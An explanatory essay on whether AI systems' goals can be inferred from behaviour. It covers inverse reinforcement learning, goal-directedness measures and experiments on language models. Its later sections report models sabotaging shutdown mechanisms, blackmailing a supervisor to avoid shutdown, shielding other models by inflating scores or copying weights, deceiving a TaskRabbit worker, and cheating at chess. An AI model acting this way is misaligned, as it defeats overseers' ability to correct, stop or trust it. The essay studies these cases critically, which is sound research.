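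The usual remedy is to assume that the agent sometimes picks the worse option, but does so less often when the difference in value is larger. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an option is proportional to e<sup>β × value</sup>, where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the better option. For two options, the odds of going left are e<sup>β × difference</sup>, where the difference is the left reward minus the right reward. The observed odds are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1, so β × difference = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

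The observer has one equation with two unknowns, β and the difference in reward, and can calculate only their product. If β is 1, the reward on the left is larger by 2.2. If β is 10, the difference is 0.22, and if β is 0.1, it is 22. A strong wish pursued carelessly can produce the same 90 trials as a weak wish pursued carefully. More trials would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate β from the difference in reward.

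Noise does help an observer compare the strengths of a single agent's wishes. If the same agent also prefers right to a third option by 3 to 1, then β times that difference is ln 3, which is half of ln 9. As long as β stays the same, the first difference is twice the second, which the observer could not have learned from an agent that always took the better option. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use a related kind of noisy behaviour to narrow down the reward, by observing the agent under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Comparing the strength of one agent's wishes with another's requires knowing how careful each agent is. People often ask how much somebody wants something, and calling the scale a matter of units sets that question aside, although it is reasonable for an optimal agent.

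The choices do not even show which way the agent wants to go. The equation also holds if β is −1 and the difference is −2.2, which describes an agent that wants to go right but usually goes left. Swapping the cables to a robot's two motors would produce such an agent, because every command to turn right would turn it left. A better-designed experiment would not reveal the error. If the robot reversed its choices perfectly, Amin and Singh's observer would see, in every maze, exactly what an agent with the opposite reward would do, and would calculate that opposite reward very precisely.

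### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity doesn't justify choosing the simpler explanation over the backwards agent, which most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A perfect reasoner has a different planner from a person who forgets things and puts off unpleasant jobs. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The task is to split that policy into a planner and a reward.

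Without further assumptions, any reward will do. For every policy and every reward there is a planner that connects them, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Three of the absurd splits are especially short to describe, and they would apply to the tax agent as follows:

- The agent has no goals at all, and its planner simply produces the actions it took.
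- The agent looks only at the immediate reward, and it gets a reward of 1 for each action it in fact takes and 0 for any other.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy with very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs need only a line or two of code beyond the policy, so they are about as simple as any such pair can be.

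A sensible account of a person has to contain more information than the absurd pairs do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate this bias from what people want, one must specify its strength for each person and each type of good, such as chocolate or wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour counts as rational, and the policy doesn't contain the answer. A rule that favours short descriptions will therefore favour the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but label it a conjecture.

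Their result about the backwards agent is firmer. If we take a sensible pair, negate the reward, and have the planner reverse whatever reward it receives, the policy stays the same and the description is only two minus signs longer. Simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. The length of a program does depend on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the sensible pair could be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their claim to languages in which simple operations such as negation have short programs. To design a language that favours the sensible pair, someone would already have to know which pair that was.

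Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers what an observer can conclude from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. People use more than that to interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wishes are likely and which choices are reasonable. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer a person's wishes. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

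### What modest assumptions restore

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann rule will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent sometimes takes every action but takes its best actions most often. This condition excludes the robot with the swapped cables, but it does not require the noise to follow any particular formula. The result also assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the environment. The observer then learns what the agent would do at its best, but not necessarily how it ranks all the other policies. To learn that ranking, the observer must be right about everything in the Boltzmann rule except the value of β. An observer who instead assumes perfect optimality must be exactly right about how the agent chooses.

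Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that the agent tries to reach its goal but plans only a limited distance ahead. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It gets stuck because it uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. A method that assumes goals are always achievable cannot explain this. Their program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends each plan as the agent moves, and drops the guesses that predict the moves badly. It correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that wanted it and planned badly would make this mistake. However, the program has to start from a list of possible goals.

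Errors about the agent's situation can do more damage than errors about its rationality. Skalse and Abate show that with any of the standard models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. Suppose an agent takes a small prize now instead of a large one two steps later. An observer who assumes a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 will conclude that the large prize is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as much as the small one. If γ is really 0.5, the large prize could be worth up to four times as much, and the observer has mistaken the agent's impatience for a lack of interest in it. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. However, Skalse and Abate require exactly the right optimal policies, and they expect that a nearly right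 discount factor would give nearly right policies.

They also found that even an observer with a correct model cannot be sure that the inferred reward will apply in new environments. If actions begin to have different effects, the inferred reward and the true one may lead to different best policies. This seriously limits the use of inferred goals to predict what an agent will do somewhere unfamiliar.

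### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour, which also depends on what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that the agent has a world model (an internal account of what causes what) and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can see the utility, a measure of success between 0 and 1, in the data. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where it learned.

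Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how often patients recover on each and what their blood pressure is. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two world models that the system might have. Both include five equally common types of patient, but neither the system nor the observer can see which type a patient is.

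| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug on | Recovers with the drug, first model | Recovers with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | poor | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | B only | A only |

Without the drug, the two models make identical predictions. Treatment A cures two patients in five and B cures three, so a system with either model will prefer B. With the drug, the first model predicts that A cures one in five and B cures four, while the second predicts that A cures four and B cures two. A system with the second model would switch to treatment A. The hospital could not determine which model the system has from any amount of data on the original patients.

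The data still limit what the system could believe. For patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good, the drug changes nothing, and among them A cures one and B cures two. For the other three types, the system could believe anything. In the worst case for B, it believes that A cures all three and B none. A then has four cures and B has two out of five patient types, so B's advantage is −0.4. In the worst case for A, the system believes that B cures all three and A none. B then has five cures and A has one, so A's advantage is −0.8. These are Bellot and colleagues' two bounds. Without any data, both would have been −1. Since both are still negative, the hospital cannot rule out either treatment.

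Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when a variable is fixed, as the drug fixes blood pressure. In a case this simple, the hospital can rule out A if B's advantage among the patients whose blood pressure was already good is larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure was not. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the hospital can't rule out A. It could if the drug changed the blood pressure of only one patient in ten and B's advantage among the rest was still 0.2. The condition is also necessary, so whenever it fails for every decision, there are world models that fit all the data and lead to different choices.

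An agent of this kind therefore stays predictable where it learned and in new situations that mostly resemble cases it has already met. The bounds get tighter if the observer sees the agent in several environments where it is grounded, or if the agent is given data about the new situation, such as the blood pressures at a new hospital. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded.

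Some of the agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar surroundings. Bellot and colleagues treat a decision as fair to someone if the outcome would have been just as good had that person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that it knowingly treats people unfairly. The observer also cannot show that the agent believes its decisions are even close to fair.

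All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. A trained system may instead have learned to pursue something that only correlated with success in training, as happens in goal misgeneralisation. Bellot and colleagues consider a version of the medical example in which the system pursues its own definition of health and the hospital sees only a laboratory test. If a good test result means health by the system's definition at least 90% of the time, the bounds widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the test with what the system is pursuing, both bounds return to −1, and the hospital cannot use its records to rule out any treatment the system might choose for patients on the new drug.

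## Can we measure how strongly an AI system pursues a goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent has a goal, so it will return a reward function even for a leaf blowing across a yard. Researchers have therefore looked for a separate measure that is high when a system's behaviour is organised around a goal and close to zero for the leaf. They call this property goal-directedness but do not always define it the same way, and a system can score high on one measure and low on another.

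### Better than a coin toss

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate goal-directedness based on Dennett's view of goals. A system counts as more goal-directed the more a candidate goal improves an observer's predictions of its behaviour.

The observer draws up a causal model of what the system responds to, what it can decide and what its decisions affect. They then choose a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the system. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer works out how a system with that utility function would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. When there is only one decision, these policies follow the Boltzmann rule, with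 a different β for each level of competence. The observer then finds the policy in this set that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and calculates how much better its predictions are than random guessing.

For the agent that goes left 90% of the time, suppose the candidate utility is 1 for reaching whatever is on the left and 0 otherwise. The noisy optimiser that best predicts this agent gives "left" a probability of 0.9. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. The noisy optimiser's average score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, while random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The gain over random guessing is therefore 0.368, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The gain would be 0.69 for an agent that always went left, which is the maximum with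 two options, and 0 for an agent that tossed a coin. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, for which the gain is 0.19.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β offsets it. The score therefore does not measure how much the agent wants to go left. An agent that goes left only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because reliable avoidance scores as high as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance.

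The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, because a longer task offers more chances to see evidence of a goal. Ten choices between two options, for example, allow a score of up to 6.9 nats. Raw scores from long and short tasks are therefore not comparable.

If the observer has no particular goal in mind, they can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The result depends heavily on the class. If it includes a utility function that gives 1 for whatever action the system takes, any perfectly regular behaviour gets the maximum score, which brings back one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. To avoid this, the observer can consider only utility functions that depend on chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

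Even then, a high score does not show whether a goal is instrumental. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate thing as for goals about the final one. For example, if the tax agent can affect the company's satisfaction only through the list of failed tests, it will score at least as high for goals about the list as for goals about the company's satisfaction.

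An earlier proposal produces a probability instead of a degree. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than just a device that turns inputs into outputs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method gives simpler utility functions a higher starting probability and assumes that an agent takes its best action except for some fraction of the time, when it picks at random.

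For a machine like Braitenberg's Vehicle 2b, the apparent strength of a goal depends on the rival explanation it is compared with. The goal of reaching the lamp predicts the cart's turns far better than random steering does, so the cart would score close to the maximum on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. But the goal predicts the turns little or no better than a short description of the cart's two crossed wires.

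### Unable or unwilling

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may wander about however much it wants the cheese. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability and not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a goal that someone has given it. Their score is

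(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the model is capable of − random performance).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The difficult part is finding out what a model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that split into smaller ones and tested each part separately. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the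 highest estimated heights. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's towers 16 cm, the model would score 0.5, because its improvement over random was half the simulated builder's.

In another task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared among the updates. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

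Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built its towers without doing so. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

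The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. A further test, in which the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down partway through, partly supported this. Their willingness to start again matched the ranking except among the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what it was capable of.

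All eight models are now old, so the method matters more than their scores. The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. If a model also put less than full effort into measuring a single block, the researchers would have underestimated its ability and overestimated its goal-directedness. The method also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing brevity effectively, so a low score for the assigned goal does not show that the system has no goals.

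### Consistent preferences

A system might also have goals that nobody assigned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals by asking language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

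They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ uses the normal curve to convert the value in brackets into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the AI system should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. If one set of utilities fits thousands of such choices, the system's preferences are coherent.

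Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They concluded that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense", some of them disturbing. According to their analysis, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States.

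Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from the way the question was asked. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale made the model favour one country in each pair, and its answers again ranked some countries above others. The five-point scale added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose for every pair.

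Their other experiments suggest that the problem is general. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In a simulated hiring task, the models favoured different cover letters when they were asked for reasons before giving a rating.

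The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no preference among countries. A person with a slight preference may also call two things equal until forced to choose, and developers train models to give acceptable answers on such subjects. But a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to answer neutrally is poor evidence of what Mazeika and colleagues called a "deeply ingrained" bias. Khan and colleagues tested one model on one of the findings, and measured preferences differently, so their result does not refute the wider pattern of coherence. That pattern is not clear evidence of goals, however. Consistent answers must have a common source, but the source could be a model's knowledge of what people usually prefer, and a model can rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about.

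### Fairness and patience

Economists infer preferences from choices that require giving something up. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a staff working paper published by the US Federal Reserve, applies economists' methods to ten models whose weights are public. In one game, the model decides what share of a sum of money to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models offered about half.

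Cook and colleagues explain these offers with a penalty for inequality. If the model offers a share p of up to half, the value to it is (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p), where α is the size of the penalty for getting more than the other player. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the model should share equally if α is above 0.5. The estimate of α was about 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, compared with about 0.4 for people in a meta-analysis of experiments. Google's Gemma 3 was an exception and offered almost nothing.

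This fairness depended heavily on how the researchers presented the game. An earlier version, Mistral Small 3.1, offered about 1% when asked to advise the player making the offer, but about 44% when asked to play that role itself. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers generally fell towards zero. They could also change the offers by altering a network's activity directly. They measured how its activity differed between instructions to be fair and instructions to pursue rational self-interest, then added that difference to its activity during the game. Giving the models invented characters, each with an age, job and home town, made little difference except in Gemma 3.

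Patience was harder to measure and to change. In a second task, the model played an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer a day. The worker keeps the first job they accept for life. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts indicates its discount factor. Average estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, a payment three days away is worth about half as much as one today, and at 0.2 it is worth less than 1%. But estimates for the same model and wording typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3. The smallest model accepted almost any job, so no discount factor could explain its choices. Changing the network's internal activity made Phi 4 more or less patient but had no effect on Gemma 3.

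Some of the models recognised these tasks from the economics literature. Cook and colleagues warn that such a model may answer like an economics student who remembers the solution, in which case its choice is weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it had not read about. Their parameters are best understood as describing a model in a particular setting. A model driven by fairness should still act fairly when the task changes from a game to a currency trade, but most of the models largely did not.

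### Wrong goals and scattered mistakes

Mistakes can also provide evidence about goals. A model that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it fails differently each time, it is harder to find one goal that explains all the failures. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

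Suppose a programming task has a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that never passes has an average score of 0 and no variance, so its error is all bias. A model that passes nine times out of ten has an average score of 0.9. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9.

In a case this simple, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, whatever causes the failures. A model that sabotaged one run in ten would also score 0.9. The measure can therefore reveal a goal that the model pursues all the time but miss one that it pursues only occasionally.

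Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer can't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent.

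They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size. The networks seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

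Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of more capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe training had rewarded the right thing. They acknowledge that bias, or consistent error, could dominate if the reward was badly specified, as it would be if developers rewarded the tax agent for passing tests by any means. Consistent errors do not prove that a model has a wrong goal, since a model with a false belief will also make the same mistake every time.

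### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples change MacDermott and colleagues' story of the mouse. In one, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other. A mouse looking for cheese cannot do better than one wandering at random, and an observer cannot tell them apart.

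The measure can handle this case. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally directed at the cheese. But if the score measures evidence, every mouse should score zero, because nothing a mouse does in an empty maze can show whether it wants cheese. To test that, the observer has to put cheese in the maze.

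In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the same theorem might cover this case, depending on what it means to affect a utility. But the definition is enough without the theorem, because if every policy achieves the same utility, the most random of them is pure chance, and the gain over chance is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could handle such cases, since it takes into account what an agent is able to do. As written, however, that method's formula divides by zero here, because the best possible performance equals random performance.

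A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. We can always add another condition to get a different goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. An experimenter can test any one of these distinctions, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, and compare the scores for the two goals. But the measures can only rank goals that someone has already thought of.

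Their final case has two mice that can both smell the cheese and that move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' causal diagrams do not fit this case because they describe a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Game theory has diagrams for several agents, but the calculations grow exponentially, and the observer must assume in advance whether the mice are rivals or partners. The observer could instead treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's environment and calculate a score as before, but that score would be reliable only until the second mouse changed its habits. This is a serious limitation when measuring AI agents that deal with people and with each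 other.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they define their score relative to a utility function and a causal model. Two observers who use the same utility function, causal model and records will calculate the same 0.37, so the result is not a matter of opinion. They may still disagree about which utility functions were worth trying, but Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state such assumptions.

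## Why can the same act support rival accounts of motive?

Researchers who disagree about why an AI system did something usually agree about what it did. They can often distinguish between two motives that fit the same act by changing the situation and running the system again. Some of the most thorough tests of this kind involve models that interfered with their own shutdown.

### Models that avoided shutdown

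In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI systems, tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), each model had to solve a series of basic maths problems, and after the third a warning appeared that the computer would shut down. Some OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes after the researchers had asked them to allow the shutdown.

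*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail a later study of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told the models that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

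Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

The models may have wanted to survive, or they may have wanted to finish the maths problems, which a shutdown would interrupt. They may have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Or they may have taken the warning as part of a puzzle or story and acted out the role it seemed to call for. The table shows what resistance we would expect under each explanation when one condition changes.

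| Motive | Shutdown comes after the work is done | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Model learns that it will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Continues | Stops only if obedience matters more to the model than survival | Rises |
| Finishing the task | Stops | Stops only if obedience matters more to the model than finishing | Changes little, unless the model had expected to finish later |
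| Misread instructions | Stops | Stops | Stays the same |
| Playing a part | Continues only if the scene still looks like a puzzle | Stops if the model takes the instruction seriously | May rise, because the scene is more dramatic |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes experiments of this kind, which began with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers rebuilt Palisade's set-up from its published transcripts. They counted Gemini as complying only if it responded to the warning by immediately asking for the next problem, which it did in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs it tried, for example, to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates are not comparable.

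When the researchers warned Gemini at the start that it might receive a shutdown message and must obey it, compliance rose to 84%. When it still did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning traces about completing the main task or at least saving its progress. The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems until it was shut down. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and also did so when they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

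In a final test, the researchers went back to the original, unclear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is stronger evidence against a survival motive than the results with clearer wording, because a model that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist after the maths as during it.

Resistance could come from a motive to finish the task or from a misreading of the instructions. Clear instructions help to separate these explanations, and the right one seems to vary between models. Gemini and o3 stopped resisting, or almost stopped, when the instructions made clear which one took priority. Grok 4 mostly kept resisting, which is hard to explain by confusion alone, although DeepMind did not test Grok 4.

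There is also some evidence that Gemini was playing a role. In a third of the original runs in which it did not comply, its reasoning trace included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% in runs where it disobeyed an advance warning. One of the researchers compared its situation to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end if you pick up the key. Most players would assume they had to find a way round this.

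### Palisade's reply

While the DeepMind team was writing up its work, Palisade published a follow-up in which it had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own set-up and found that it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the models were so sensitive to wording that the experiment could not show whether they had a mild preference for survival.

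In October 2025, as TRT World reported, Palisade added that models resisted more often when told "you will never run again". DeepMind, by contrast, found that the threat of replacement made no difference, but its team made that threat only after its instructions had removed all resistance. A weak wish to survive could explain both results, since it might affect a model that is unsure what to do and have no visible effect on one with clear instructions.

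The increase could come from a wish to survive or from a wish to finish the maths, because a model that will never run again also has no later chance to finish. An experimenter could distinguish these motives by telling the model that it will never run again but that another model will complete its problems.

Palisade does not insist that models resist shutdown in order to survive. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *All Compute Is Food*, its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour mainly to a strong drive to complete tasks. People still disagree about how worrying this is. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that resists shutdown for the sake of a maths test could resist it for many other reasons. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that could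 help a model reach its goal.

One of the researchers answered that a model which takes its goal from its instructions can also take limits from them. He was more afraid of a model with a lasting goal of its own, which an extra sentence in the instructions might not restrain. The experiments gave evidence of an instrumental goal that arose within one task, but he did not think they gave evidence of a drive to survive. The reader thought this distinction mattered less, because a model that concludes anew in each task that it should avoid shutdown will behave much like one with a permanent drive.

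### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad recounts, the model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic published a longer study of such scenarios as *Agentic Misalignment*.

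Survival is the obvious explanation for the threat, but most of the other motives also fit. Small changes to the story would help to tell them apart. If Claude wanted to survive, it should make the threat even when it has no work to protect. If it wanted its assigned work to succeed, it should have less reason to make the threat once it learns that its replacement will continue that work. If it was following the cues of a story, the threats should become rarer when the emails offer another way out, such as a senior manager who will hear an appeal.

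One reader of the DeepMind post cited Anthropic's study as apparent evidence that models resist shutdown even without being given a specific goal. If so, a wish to finish an assigned task cannot fully explain the resistance. But a model could still be acting out a story in which a threatened machine fights back.

More recent experiments have removed the threat to the model itself. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. The models inflated the other model's test scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Yang treats this as a third stage, after models protecting their own preferences and models turning to blackmail.

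A model that protects another model from deletion might be loyal to other AI systems, object to destroying anything valuable, or think that a low score would be unfair. A wish for its own survival would not directly explain the act. To test some of these motives, an experimenter could replace the other model with an ordinary database that is just as useful and equally close to deletion. The protection should stop if the model was acting out of loyalty to AI systems, and continue if it is generally reluctant to destroy useful things. If it stops, the experimenter would still have to check whether the model was loyal or merely knew many stories about loyal robots.

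### What went wrong in ape-language research

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think that people have often concluded too much from experiments like these. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

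A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the observation became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. But she might have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird.

The psychologist Herb Terrace initially had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" asking for an orange had no grammar and mostly repeated the same few signs. Terrace suggested that much of the signing occurred simply because the apes had learned to keep producing signs until they got what they wanted.

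Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on AI, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known example, GPT-4 claimed to be blind to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. In one, models played chess against a much stronger program, and the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. A model that was playing badly would have made such moves too. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that o3 tried to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

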